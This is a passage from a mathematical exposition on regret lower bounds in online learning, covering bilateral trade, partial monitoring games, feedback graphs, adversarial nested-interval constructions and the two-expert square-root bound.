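The price 7/16 is a less obvious case because it splits the group of buyers with values between 3/8 and 1/2, half of whom refuse it. This group meets the lowest group of sellers under $f$ and the middle group under $g$. Both groups of sellers accept 7/16, so one round in six ends with only the seller accepting in either environment.

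The probabilities also agree at every other price, as in Azar and colleagues' construction, because the groups are the same and the seller's value never exceeds the buyer's.

Every price up to 1/2 loses at least $1/3-1/4=1/12$ per round under $g$, and every price above 1/2 loses at least that much under $f$. With $\Delta=1/12$, the general argument gives regret of at least $T/24$. A broker who flips a coin between 3/8 and 5/8 each round has regret of exactly $T/24$ under both densities. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns about 292 on average, compared with about 333 for the best price.

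If the broker could see the valuations, one round would be enough to tell $f$ from $g$, because the squares of $f$ don't overlap those of $g$. A broker who knew that $f$ and $g$ were the only candidates would then have total regret of at most 1/12.

The broker's price does not have to be exact. Missing 3/8 by 0.01 loses at most about 0.015 per round under $f$. More generally, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that if the joint density of the valuations is at most $M$, changing the price by $\delta$ changes the expected gain by at most $4M\delta$. A fairly fine grid therefore always contains a good price, which rules out needles. The broker can easily find both candidate prices but cannot learn which one is better.

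This pair, too, depends on correlation between the seller's and the buyer's values. If the values are independent and have bounded densities, the minimax regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. The needle family makes regret linear if the bounded-density assumption is dropped, and $f$ and $g$ make it linear if independence is dropped. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call the problem with $f$ and $g$ a "lack of observability", to distinguish it from the needle in a haystack.

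### A single bit fails even with independent values

The $T/24$ lower bound on regret for correlated valuations still holds with one-bit feedback, because the broker can learn no more than before. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also argue that a broker who posts one price and sees one bit has linear regret when the valuations are independent and have bounded densities, whereas two bits allow $T^{2/3}$ regret in that class.

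In one environment, $S$ and $B$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. A price $p$ produces a trade with probability $p(1-p)$ and has an expected gain of $p(1-p)/2$, so the best price is 1/2. The other environment has independent values with densities

$$f_{S'}(s)=\frac{4\,(4-2s^3+s^2)}{(s^3-s^2+4)^2},\qquad f_{B'}(b)=b\big(b-\tfrac12\big)(b-1)+1 .$$

Integrating these gives the probability that each side accepts:

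$$\Pr[S'\le p]=\frac{4p}{4-p^2+p^3},\qquad \Pr[B'\ge p]=\frac{(1-p)(4-p^2+p^3)}{4}.$$

The long factor cancels in the product, which leaves $p(1-p)$ again, so trades are equally frequent in the two environments at every price. At a price of 1/2, for example, the seller accepts with probability 16/31 and the buyer with probability 31/64, and both accept with probability 1/4.

The expected gain differs because it also depends on how far the valuations lie from the price. In the second environment, the gain is still rising at 1/2, and the best price, computed numerically, is about 0.5014. No price is best in both environments, so the regret is linear.

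The constant from this pair is very small. A broker who posts the price halfway between the two optima loses about $2\times10^{-7}$ per round in either environment, or roughly 0.2 over a million rounds. The example settles how worst-case regret grows with $T$, but it is not evidence that a one-bit broker with independent values would lose much in practice. The lower bound for correlated values, $T/24$, is much larger.

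A broker with two-bit feedback could tell these environments apart. It would see sellers accept a price of 1/2 in 51.6% of rounds instead of 50%, a difference it could reliably detect after several thousand rounds.

### Which finite games can be learned

Researchers have fully settled which games with finitely many actions and outcomes contain such a pair. In these games, called partial monitoring games, the learner knows the loss $\ell(a,i)$ and the feedback $\varphi(a,i)$ for every action $a$ and outcome $i$. Aldo Rustichini began their study in 1999. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer identified the games with linear regret in 2001, as *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts. Bartók and colleagues classified almost all the others in 2014, leaving out games with certain actions that are never the only best choice but can still provide information. Lattimore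 and Szepesvári completed the classification in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018). The minimax regret of every finite game is 0 or of order $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$, with a possible logarithmic factor in the $\sqrt T$ case. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removes that factor.

What separates the classes is whether the learner can estimate differences between losses. Call two actions neighbours if each is the best choice for some mixtures of outcomes and the two sets of mixtures share a border. A game is globally observable if, for all neighbours $a$ and $b$, there is a function $v$ of the action played and the feedback seen such that

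$$\sum_{d} v\big(d,\varphi(d,i)\big)=\ell(a,i)-\ell(b,i)\qquad\text{for every outcome } i .$$

If a learner plays each action $d$ with probability $p_d>0$ and records $v(d,z)/p_d$ after seeing feedback $z$, the recorded value equals the loss difference on average. The learner does not need to know either loss individually.

Suppose no such $v$ exists for some neighbours $a$ and $b$. By linear algebra, there is then a direction $w$ such that shifting the outcome probabilities along $w$ changes the loss difference between $a$ and $b$ but not the distribution of any action's feedback. Let $u$ be a mixture on the border, where $a$ and $b$ are equally good, and consider the environments $u+\varepsilon w$ and $u-\varepsilon w$ for a small $\varepsilon$. The feedback has the same distribution in both environments, but $a$ is better in one and $b$ in the other. Since $\varepsilon$ depends only on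 the game, the regret is linear.

Local observability also requires that $v$ use only $a$, $b$ and actions that are optimal whenever $a$ and $b$ are both optimal, so the learner can compare two nearly tied actions without playing a bad one. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the difference between the two middle classes by how much regret the learner incurs to gain information, which is small in "easy" games and large in "hard" ones.

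A simple spam-filtering problem from Lattimore and Szepesvári can fall into any of the four classes. The learner labels each message "spam" or "not spam" and loses 1 if the label is wrong, but it isn't told whether the label was right. It may instead answer "don't know", in which case it loses $c$ and sees the correct label.

| Version of the filter | What the learner can estimate | Minimax regret |
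|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | nothing to learn, "don't know" is always optimal | 0 |
| $0<c\le 1/2$ | locally observable | order $\sqrt T$ |
| $c>1/2$ | globally but not locally observable | order $T^{2/3}$ |
| no "don't know" option | not globally observable | order $T$ |

When $c<1/2$, "don't know" is the best answer if spam and legitimate mail are about equally common, so the learner loses little reward by asking for the truth when it is unsure. When $c>1/2$, it loses reward every time it asks. Without the "don't know" option, the filter plays matching pennies with no feedback about the outcome. The signal is always the same, so the learner cannot use it to estimate the difference in loss between its two actions, which is $-1$ for one outcome and $+1$ for the other.

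Bilateral trade becomes a finite game if prices and valuations lie on a grid. If we replace each square of $f$ and $g$ with its corner where the seller's value is highest and the buyer's is lowest, the two environments still produce the same feedback and the gap is still 1/12. So the grid version is not globally observable either, provided the grid contains those corner values. Rounding prices makes the needle family easy but does not help here.

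One response to linear bounds of this kind is to weaken the benchmark, which lowers the regret without increasing what the learner earns. Rustichini's original notion of regret compares the learner with the best guarantee available to a player who knows the feedback distribution of every action but not which of the environments consistent with it is the true one. In matching pennies in the dark, this benchmark is a loss of 1/2 per round, which a learner matches by flipping coins. If $f$ and $g$ were the only possible environments in bilateral trade, the benchmark would be 7/24 per round, which the coin-flipping broker earns. With Rustichini's regret no finite game is hopeless, and Lattimore notes that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is always achievable.

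### Actions that reveal the losses of other actions

The observability condition has a simpler form when the feedback consists of losses. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) draws an arrow from action $i$ to action $j$ if playing $i$ reveals the loss of $j$. Under full feedback, each action has arrows to all actions, including itself, while under bandit feedback it has an arrow only to itself.

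An action with no incoming arrow makes the regret linear in $T$. Suppose every other action loses 1/2 in each round, and this one loses either 0 in every round or 1 in every round. A learner that plays it $N$ times on average has regret $(T-N)/2$ if its loss is 0 and $N/2$ if its loss is 1. These regrets sum to $T/2$, so at least one of them is $T/4$ or more, which is the constant that Alon and colleagues prove.

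If every action has an incoming arrow, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when each action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the other actions, and of order $T^{2/3}$ otherwise. Suppose there are ten actions with full feedback. If we hide the first action's loss whenever the learner plays that action, the regret remains of order $\sqrt T$. If we also hide that loss when the learner plays the second action, the regret rises to order $T^{2/3}$, even though the other eight actions still reveal it. The regret becomes linear only when no action reveals that loss.

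So a learner that never sees its own loss can still have low regret. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who chooses one of $K$ places to stand each day. Any criminal who sees the officer slips away unnoticed, and each evening the officer gets a report of the crimes committed everywhere else. The officer never learns whether standing there prevented a crime, yet the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, the same as with full feedback.

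### Why needles escape the finite classification

Needle families lead to linear regret because they contain many candidates, even though the learner can tell any two of their environments apart. In the family of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, posting a price between two candidate positions soon reveals which is the true one.

The finite classification fixes the game first and then lets $T$ grow. With $M$ actions under bandit feedback, each action reveals its own loss, so the game is locally observable and belongs to the $\sqrt T$ class for every finite $M\ge2$. But the constant in front of $\sqrt T$ grows with $M$, and no finite constant works for a game with infinitely many actions. The needle bound instead fixes $T$ first and then chooses a position that the learner is unlikely to have tried.

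The theorem of Alon and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. Its bound for the $\sqrt T$ class is $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between different members. Under bandit feedback, $\alpha$ is the number of actions. The theorem requires $T$ to be at least the cube of that number, so with 1,000 actions it applies only when $T$ is at least a billion.

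The four-way division also fails for games with finitely many actions but infinitely many outcomes. Lattimore proves that for every exponent $p$ between 1/2 and 1, some such game has minimax regret that grows like $T^p$, up to factors smaller than any power of $T$.

The theory for infinite action sets is incomplete and mostly covers linear games, in which losses and signals depend linearly on an unknown vector. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves the same four classes for linear games with finitely many actions, but reports that with a continuum of actions the rate also depends on the curvature of the action set. It calls a full classification of continuous games an open question. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) extends the observability conditions to linear games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes,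 again with rates of $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$.

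## Hiding the best action from a learner who sees every outcome

The linear lower bounds above depend on limited feedback, since a broker who saw both valuations after each round would soon find the needle price or tell the densities $f$ and $g$ apart. With full feedback and $M$ actions, good algorithms keep regret to order $\sqrt{T\log M}$, even against an oblivious adversary.

That guarantee does not cover prices, however, because they form a continuum. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that in bilateral trade an oblivious adversary can force regret of at least $T/4$ on any broker, even one with full feedback.

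### One price inside every interval

The adversary uses two kinds of valuation pairs. In a left pair, the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's value $b$ is close to 1/2, so trade happens only if the price is at most $b$. In a right pair, the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's value $s$ is close to 1/2, so trade happens only if the price is at least $s$. The gain from trade is about 1/2 in both cases.

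To place the pairs, the adversary keeps a hidden interval of prices, which starts with a small width $w$ and is centred on 1/2. In each round it does the following:

1. It cuts the hidden interval into thirds. The candidate left pair has $b$ at the top of the left third, and the candidate right pair has $s$ at the bottom of the right third.
2. It works out the probability that the learner will post a price of at most $b$. If this probability is at most 1/2, the adversary plays the left pair and keeps the left third as its new hidden interval.
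3. Otherwise it plays the right pair and keeps the right third.

No price produces a trade for both candidate pairs, because $b<s$. If the learner posts a price of at most $b$ with probability above 1/2, it posts a price of at least $s$ with probability below 1/2. So the adversary can always choose a pair for which a trade happens with probability at most 1/2.

The adversary can do all of this before play starts. Under full feedback, the learner in round $t$ knows only the earlier valuations, which the adversary chose, and its own random draws. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can average over those draws without seeing them.

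Each hidden interval lies inside the previous one, and closed intervals nested in this way always have a point in common. Call it $p^*$. After a left pair $(0,b)$, every later hidden interval lies at or below $b$, and after a right pair $(s,1)$, every later one lies at or above $s$. The price $p^*$ therefore trades in every round. Since $b$ and $s$ stay within $w/2$ of 1/2, each of these trades gains at least $(1-w)/2$, and the learner misses each with probability at least 1/2:

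$$R_T\ \ge\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}(b_t-s_t)\Pr[\text{no trade in round }t]\ \ge\ T\cdot\frac{1-w}{2}\cdot\frac12=\frac{(1-w)\,T}{4}.$$

We can make the width $w$ arbitrarily small, so the minimax regret is at least $T/4$. Over 1,000 rounds, always playing $p^*$ earns about 500, while the learner earns at most about 250.

A deterministic learner does even worse, because it trades with probability 0 or 1 and the adversary always picks the pair it misses. Suppose $w=0.09$, so the hidden interval runs from 0.455 to 0.545, and the learner always posts the middle of the range of prices that would have traded in every round so far. The first three rounds go like this:

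| Round | Candidate left pair | Candidate right pair | Learner's price | Pair played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.485) | (0.515, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.485) |
| 2 | (0, 0.465) | (0.475, 1) | 0.2425 | (0.475, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0.4783) | (0.4817, 1) | 0.48 | (0, 0.4783) |

The learner has earned nothing, while any price from 0.475 to 0.4783 would have earned about 1.49. It knows better and better which prices would have worked in the past, but this does not help it with the next pair.

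A learner who flips a fair coin each round between the two ends of the first hidden interval trades half the time. Its regret is about $T/4$, so the bound cannot be improved for these sequences.

The middle third keeps the two candidate pairs apart. If the adversary cut the hidden interval in half, both pairs would trade at the midpoint, and the learner could post the midpoint every time. Any other gap would also work. The thirds come from the Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

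### At most half of the best price

Azar and colleagues simplify the construction by using a fair coin to choose between the left and the right pair. No price trades with both, so every learner trades with probability at most 1/2, even one that knows the procedure and can work out both pairs. The sequence no longer depends on the learner, as Yao's principle requires.

This version also gives a bound on $\alpha$-regret. The best price earns at least $(1-w)/2$ per round, and the learner earns at most $(1+w)/4$ on average. For $\alpha=2-\varepsilon$, the $\alpha$-regret per round is therefore at least

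$$\frac{1-w}{2}-(2-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+w}{4}=\frac{\varepsilon+\varepsilon w-4w}{4}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{8}\qquad\text{if } w\le\frac{\varepsilon}{8}.$$

So no learner can have sublinear $\alpha$-regret for any constant $\alpha$ below 2. With $\alpha=1.9$, for example, the $\alpha$-regret is at least $T/80$.

Suppose the learner uses only a grid of $T+1$ equally spaced prices. Azar and colleagues apply Multiplicative Weights, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts probability toward the actions with the highest total reward so far. Its regret relative to the best grid price is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln(T+1)}$, or about 7,400 over a million rounds. But after a dozen or so rounds, the hidden interval usually lies strictly between two neighbouring grid prices. From then on, the lower neighbour trades only with left pairs and the upper one only with right pairs, so each earns about half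 as much as $p^*$, which explains the factor of two. The learner therefore earns about 250,000 less than $p^*$, even though it nearly matches the best grid price.

The lemma on neighbouring grid prices implies that a hidden price can never do much better than this. The barrier with full feedback is therefore exactly 2, and sublinear 2-regret is achievable. A broker with a single price and two-bit feedback cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the best price's gain.

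### Hiding a threshold instead of a price

*Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) studies a broker who keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Posting the same price to both would bring no profit, so the broker needs a richer set of actions.

In each round, the broker announces a mechanism, a rule that takes the values both sides report and decides whether they trade and what the payments are. Honest reporting must be the best choice for each side whatever the other reports, and it must never leave either side worse off. Under these conditions, the broker only chooses the set $A$ of pairs $(s,b)$ of seller's and buyer's values that trade, and $A$ determines the payments. If $A$ contains a pair, it must also contain every pair with a lower $s$, a higher $b$ or both. The seller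 receives the highest value she could have reported without losing the trade, and the buyer pays the lowest value he could have reported without losing it.

Because both sides report honestly, the broker sees both valuations after every round and can calculate what any mechanism would have earned. The benchmark is the best fixed mechanism in hindsight.

The exact shape of $A$ matters, as an example with two valuation pairs shows. Suppose the seller's and buyer's valuations are $(0,1/2)$ or $(\delta,1)$ with equal probability, where $\delta$ is tiny. The best mechanism charges the buyer 1/2 if the seller's value is 0 and 1 if it is $\delta$, for an average profit of about 3/4. A mechanism that treats both sellers alike charges the buyer the same price in both cases. It can charge 1/2 and always trade, or charge 1 and trade half the time, earning about 1/2 either way. Any grid fixed in advance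 has this problem if its spacing is larger than $\delta$.

If the two pairs stay the same, the broker soon sees both and can draw the boundary between 0 and $\delta$. The adversary therefore has to keep producing new pairs. It starts with the interval from 0 to $\delta$, which now contains possible sellers' values, and marks the points $a$ and $b$ at one third and two thirds of its length. Then it flips a fair coin:

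- For a low pair, the seller's value is $b$ and the buyer's value is 1/2. The adversary keeps the right third of the interval.
- For a high pair, the seller's value is $a$ and the buyer's value is 1. The adversary keeps the left third.

With $\delta=0.09$, the first three rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Interval | Possible low pair | Possible high pair | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.09 | (0.06, 0.5) | (0.03, 1) | low |
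| 2 | 0.06 to 0.09 | (0.08, 0.5) | (0.07, 1) | high |
| 3 | 0.06 to 0.07 | (0.0667, 0.5) | (0.0633, 1) | low |

The next interval runs from 0.0667 to 0.07. Any threshold $\tau$ strictly inside it, such as 0.068, separates the sellers in the low pairs, whose values were 0.06 and 0.0667, from the seller in the high pair, whose value was 0.07.

Such a threshold exists for any sequence of coin flips and any number of rounds. Everything that follows a low pair lies to the right of its seller's value, and everything that follows a high pair lies to the left. So every seller's value in a low pair is at or below the lower end of the final interval, every seller's value in a high pair is at or above the upper end, and any $\tau$ inside the interval works.

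In hindsight, the broker should have used a mechanism that trades if the seller's value is at most $\tau$ and the buyer's at least 1/2, or if the seller's value is at most $\delta$ and the buyer's is 1. On a low pair, the buyer pays 1/2 and the seller receives $\tau$. On a high pair, the buyer pays 1 and the seller receives $\delta$. With $\tau=0.068$, the profits in the three rounds are 0.432, 0.91 and 0.432. In general, the expected profit per round is at least

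$$\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12-\delta\big)+\tfrac12(1-\delta)=\tfrac34-\delta .$$

Now consider a broker who knows the procedure and all earlier rounds, but not the next coin flip. The possible high pair has a lower seller's value and a higher buyer's value than the possible low pair, so any mechanism that trades with the low pair must also trade with the high one. This leaves three possibilities:

- If the mechanism trades with neither pair, it earns nothing.
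- If it trades with both, the buyer never pays more than 1/2, so the profit is at most 1/2.
- If it trades only with the high pair, it earns at most 1, and the coin lands on high half the time, so the expected profit is at most 1/2.

In round 1 of the example, trading with both pairs earns at most $0.5-0.06=0.44$, and trading only with the high pair earns at most $(1-0.03)/2=0.485$ on average.

No broker can expect more than 1/2 per round, while the best mechanism in hindsight earns almost 3/4. The regret is at least $(1/4-\delta)\,T$, so the minimax regret is at least $T/4$, as for gain from trade. For $\alpha=3/2-\varepsilon$ and $\delta=\varepsilon/4$, the $\alpha$-regret per round is at least

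$$\Big(\frac34-\delta\Big)-\Big(\frac32-\varepsilon\Big)\cdot\frac12=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}-\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

A broker therefore can't guarantee any fraction of the optimum above 2/3, even if we allow a sublinear shortfall. Over 1,000 rounds with a very small $\delta$, the best mechanism earns about 750 on average. To guarantee 70% of that, a broker would need to earn 525, but no broker can expect more than 500.

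### Rare high values

Di Gregorio and colleagues adapted their sequence from an earlier one for joint ads. *Selling Joint Ads* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) studies a website that sells one advertising slot to two parties who both benefit from the ad, such as Nike and a shop that sells its shoes. The website shows the ad for both or neither, and its revenue is the sum of their payments.

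One party's value comes from a shrinking interval between 0 and $\delta$, as the seller's did above. The other party's value is 1 with a small probability $\zeta$, and $\zeta$ otherwise. The website can accept both kinds of pairs for about $\zeta$ each, or accept only the rare high pairs and earn about 1 with probability $\zeta$. Its expected revenue is at most $\zeta+\delta$ either way. The best mechanism in hindsight again separates the two kinds with a threshold and earns at least

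$$\zeta\cdot 1+(1-\zeta)\,\zeta=\zeta\,(2-\zeta).$$

When $\zeta$ is small and $\delta$ is much smaller, this is almost twice what the website can earn. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that no learner can guarantee more than half of the best mechanism's revenue.

The unequal coin also works for the broker's profit. If the buyer's value is 1 with probability $\zeta$ and $\zeta$ otherwise, the same three cases show that the broker earns at most $\zeta$ per round, while the best mechanism earns at least $\zeta(2-\zeta)-\delta$. With $\zeta=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.19. As $\zeta$ and $\delta$ shrink, their ratio approaches 1/2, so 2/3 is not the true limit for profit either, and no broker can guarantee any fraction of the optimum above 1/2. The fair coin gives a weaker result because high pairs are so common that a broker who trades only with them already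 earns two thirds of the optimum.

### The same valuations in random order

These lower bounds depend on the order in which the pairs arrive. For example, if 1,000 pairs from the coin-flip version for gain from trade, with a very small $w$, arrive in their original order, every learner has expected regret of at least about 250.

Now shuffle the pairs, and let the learner post the highest seller's value it has seen so far, starting with 0. All the pairs trade at $p^*$, so no seller's value is above $p^*$ and no buyer's value is below it. The learner's price is therefore never too high for a buyer. It fails only if the new seller's value is higher than all earlier ones, which in a random order happens in round $t$ with probability at most $1/t$. The expected number of failures is at most

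$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{1000}\approx 7.5,$$

and each costs about 1/2, so the regret is less than 4.

In the original order, the next pair always falls inside the range that the earlier pairs left open, and it splits that range in a direction the learner can't predict. An iid environment can't keep doing this, because each new pair has the same distribution as the old ones, so it is unlikely to fall inside the range they left open. It also can't hide a single exact price, as the needle family does, because a learner with full feedback soon sees that price.

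Most iid environments have no price that always trades, but a broker can still learn in them. For gain from trade, the broker can reach the $\sqrt T$ regret rate of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues by always posting the price that would have earned the most so far, regardless of how the two valuations depend on each other.

Profit is harder to learn from iid valuations because the broker chooses a whole region instead of one number. Di Gregorio and colleagues describe a distribution for which, after any number of samples, some mechanism would have earned nothing on those samples but earns at least 1/4 per round on average from new pairs. This mechanism excludes the points the broker has already seen. The broker therefore can't estimate the profit of every mechanism at once. Their algorithm finds the mechanism that would have earned the most so far and plays a simplified version of it. This gives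 regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The same approach works for joint ads, where Aggarwal and colleagues had proved a bound of order $T^{3/4}$.

| Problem with full feedback | Regret with iid valuations | Regret against an oblivious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a price to one buyer | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Gain from trade, one price | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Broker's profit | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | $T$ |
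| Joint ads | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | $T$ |

The first row shows that a continuum of actions alone does not create the gap. If a seller posts a price $p$ to one buyer, the revenue is $p$ when the buyer's value is at least $p$ and zero otherwise. Lowering the price by 0.01 never loses a sale and reduces the revenue by at most 0.01, for any sequence of buyers. A fine grid therefore always contains a price almost as good as the best one. In bilateral trade, a small change in either direction can lose the trade, because the seller may refuse a lower price and the buyer may refuse a higher one.

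Di Gregorio and colleagues point out that many classical problems, including prediction with experts, bandits and partial monitoring, do not have such a gap. Those problems usually have a finite number of actions.

### Learning a threshold online

The nested intervals are a version of a well-known difficulty in online classification. Suppose in each round a learner sees a number between 0 and 1, guesses whether it is above or below an unknown threshold, and then finds out the answer. The adversary can always show the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be, starting with 1/2 and then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer. If a fair coin decides each answer, the learner is wrong half the time on average, yet some threshold agrees with every answer.

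The Littlestone dimension, which goes back to Nick Littlestone's work in the 1980s, measures how long an adversary can continue in this way. It is the largest depth $d$ of a complete binary tree of questions in which each of the $2^d$ possible sequences of answers agrees with some rule in the class. By a standard result, a learner can guarantee sublinear regret against an adversary exactly when this dimension is finite. It is infinite for thresholds on an interval, since the adversary can always choose another point in the remaining range.

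The corresponding measure for iid data is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold has the smaller of two points above it and the larger below it. So a learner can easily find a threshold from iid examples but has no guarantee against an adversary.

In bilateral trade, the hidden price $p^*$ is the threshold. A left pair reveals that $p^*$ is at most $b$, and a right pair reveals that it is at least $s$. Every sequence of left and right pairs is consistent with some price, so these pairs form a tree of unlimited depth. When the goal is profit, the threshold $\tau$ separates the sellers the mechanism should match with a buyer's price of 1/2 from those it should match with a price of 1. The broker's set of mechanisms is much larger than a set of thresholds, but the thresholds alone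 are enough for the lower bound.

With $M$ possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is at most $\log_2 M$. If both prices and valuations lie on a grid of a million values, the adversary can keep splitting the range for only about 20 rounds. At an average loss of about 1/4 per round, the learner loses about 5 in one pass through the construction. On the continuum, the adversary can keep splitting indefinitely, but it needs extreme precision. If the hidden interval starts with width 0.09, it is shorter than $10^{-15}$ after 30 rounds.

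## The two-expert instance and the square-root lower bound

With full feedback and finitely many actions, standard algorithms keep regret to order $\sqrt T$. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate, even with two actions and iid outcomes, because the closer the actions are in quality, the more data a learner needs to find the better one, and it makes mistakes while collecting that data.

### Two actions and a biased coin

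The hard instance comes from prediction with two experts. In each round one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the learner then sees which one won. A biased coin decides the winner. In environment $P^1$, action 1 wins with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. In environment $P^2$, it wins with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. The learner may know $\varepsilon$, but not which action the coin favours. The wrong action earns $\varepsilon$ less per round on average than the right one.

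A natural strategy is to play the action that has won more rounds so far, and to pick at random if the two are tied. If $P^1$ and $P^2$ are equally likely, no learner has lower average regret. The table gives the regret of this strategy over a million rounds.

| Bias $\varepsilon$ | Regret over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.00125 | 265 |
| 0.0001 | 47 |

The learner soon finds the better action if the bias $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and it hardly matters which action it plays if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The regret is at most $1/(2\varepsilon)$ because the learner accumulates evidence about which action is better, and at most $\varepsilon T/2$ because it plays the better action at least half the time. These two bounds are equal at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$, and the hardest bias is close to that value.

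### KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

To prove a lower bound for every learner, including learners in more complicated games, we need a general limit on how well anyone can tell two distributions apart. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a finite set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The logarithm measures how much evidence the outcome $x$ gives for $P$ over $Q$, and the KL divergence is its average when $P$ is the true distribution. The divergence is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Divergences add over independent samples, so $n$ samples have $n$ times the divergence of one.

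Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a statement about probabilities. For every event $A$,

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)} .$$

Take a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.1$. The divergence for one toss is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.55}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45}=-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.1^2)\approx 0.0050 .$$

For 100 tosses the bound is about 0.50, so the probability of any event differs by at most about 0.50 between the two coins. The largest difference is 0.38, for the event "at least 53 heads", which has probability 0.31 with the fair coin and 0.69 with the biased one.

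The same calculation gives a lower bound on the number of tosses a reliable test needs. To identify the coin with 95% probability, whichever coin it is, we need an event whose probabilities in the two cases differ by at least 0.9. By Pinsker's inequality, the total divergence must then be at least 1.62, which takes at least 323 tosses. The actual number is about 1,080. The divergence per toss is roughly proportional to the square of the bias, so halving the bias requires about four times as many tosses.

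### The bound for every learner

By Yao's principle, we can choose $P^1$ or $P^2$ with equal probability and consider a deterministic learner. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of rounds in which it plays each action, and write $\mathbb{E}^1$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for averages in the two environments. The learner's average regret is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}^1[N_2]+\mathbb{E}^2[N_1]\Big).$$

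The two expectations belong to different environments, so we can't add them directly. We therefore compare both with a third environment $P^0$, in which the coin is fair. This step is called a change of measure. The learner's choice in round $t$ depends only on the $t-1$ earlier tosses, so "the learner plays action 2 in round $t$" is an event about those tosses. One toss has divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P^0,P^1)=-\frac12\ln(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is at most $2\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon\le 1/2$. Pinsker's inequality gives

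$$\Pr\nolimits^1[\text{plays 2 in round }t]\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits^0[\text{plays 2 in round }t]-\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(t-1)\cdot 2\varepsilon^2}\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits^0[\text{plays 2 in round }t]-\varepsilon\sqrt T .$$

Summing over all rounds, $\mathbb{E}^1[N_2]\ge \mathbb{E}^0[N_2]-\varepsilon T\sqrt T$. In the same way, $\mathbb{E}^2[N_1]\ge \mathbb{E}^0[N_1]-\varepsilon T\sqrt T$. Under $P^0$ the two counts can be added, and they sum to $T$. The average regret is therefore at least

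$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,T\,\big(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt T\big)=\frac{\sqrt T}{16}\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon=\frac{1}{4\sqrt T}.$$

So every learner has regret of at least $\sqrt T/16$ in one of the two environments. For a million rounds, the chosen bias is 0.00025. Action 1 is then expected to win 500,125 rounds in one environment and 499,875 in the other, but chance alone moves the number of wins by about 500 in either direction, so even after the last round the learner can do little better than guess which environment it is in.

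As in the needle family with finitely many actions, the environments must change with the horizon, because for any fixed bias $\varepsilon$ a good learner's regret stops growing at about $1/(2\varepsilon)$.

### How close the bound is to the best algorithms

If an adversary can fix any sequence it likes, a fair coin is enough to force regret of order $\sqrt T$. Suppose it draws the sequence of winners by tossing a fair coin before play. Every learner wins half the rounds on average. In hindsight, though, one action has usually won more than the other, and the difference between their wins is the distance that a random walk of $T$ steps ends from its starting point. The leader has won $T/2$ rounds plus half that distance. On average the distance is about $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$, so some sequence forces regret of about

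$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}}\approx 0.40\sqrt T .$$

Thomas Cover found in 1967 that this is the best possible guarantee as $T$ grows, and *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) recovers the value from the random walk. The argument uses a fair coin, so neither action is better on average and the regret in that environment is zero. An iid lower bound therefore needs a biased coin.

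Cover's algorithm plays the trailing action with the probability that a random walk over the remaining rounds would overtake the leader, plus half the probability of a tie. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{T/2\pi}+0.5$, but it needs on the order of $T^2$ preparatory calculations and only handles losses of 0 or 1. In *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022) give an algorithm that handles all losses between 0 and 1, does constant work per round, and has regret at most $\sqrt{T/2\pi}+1.3$.

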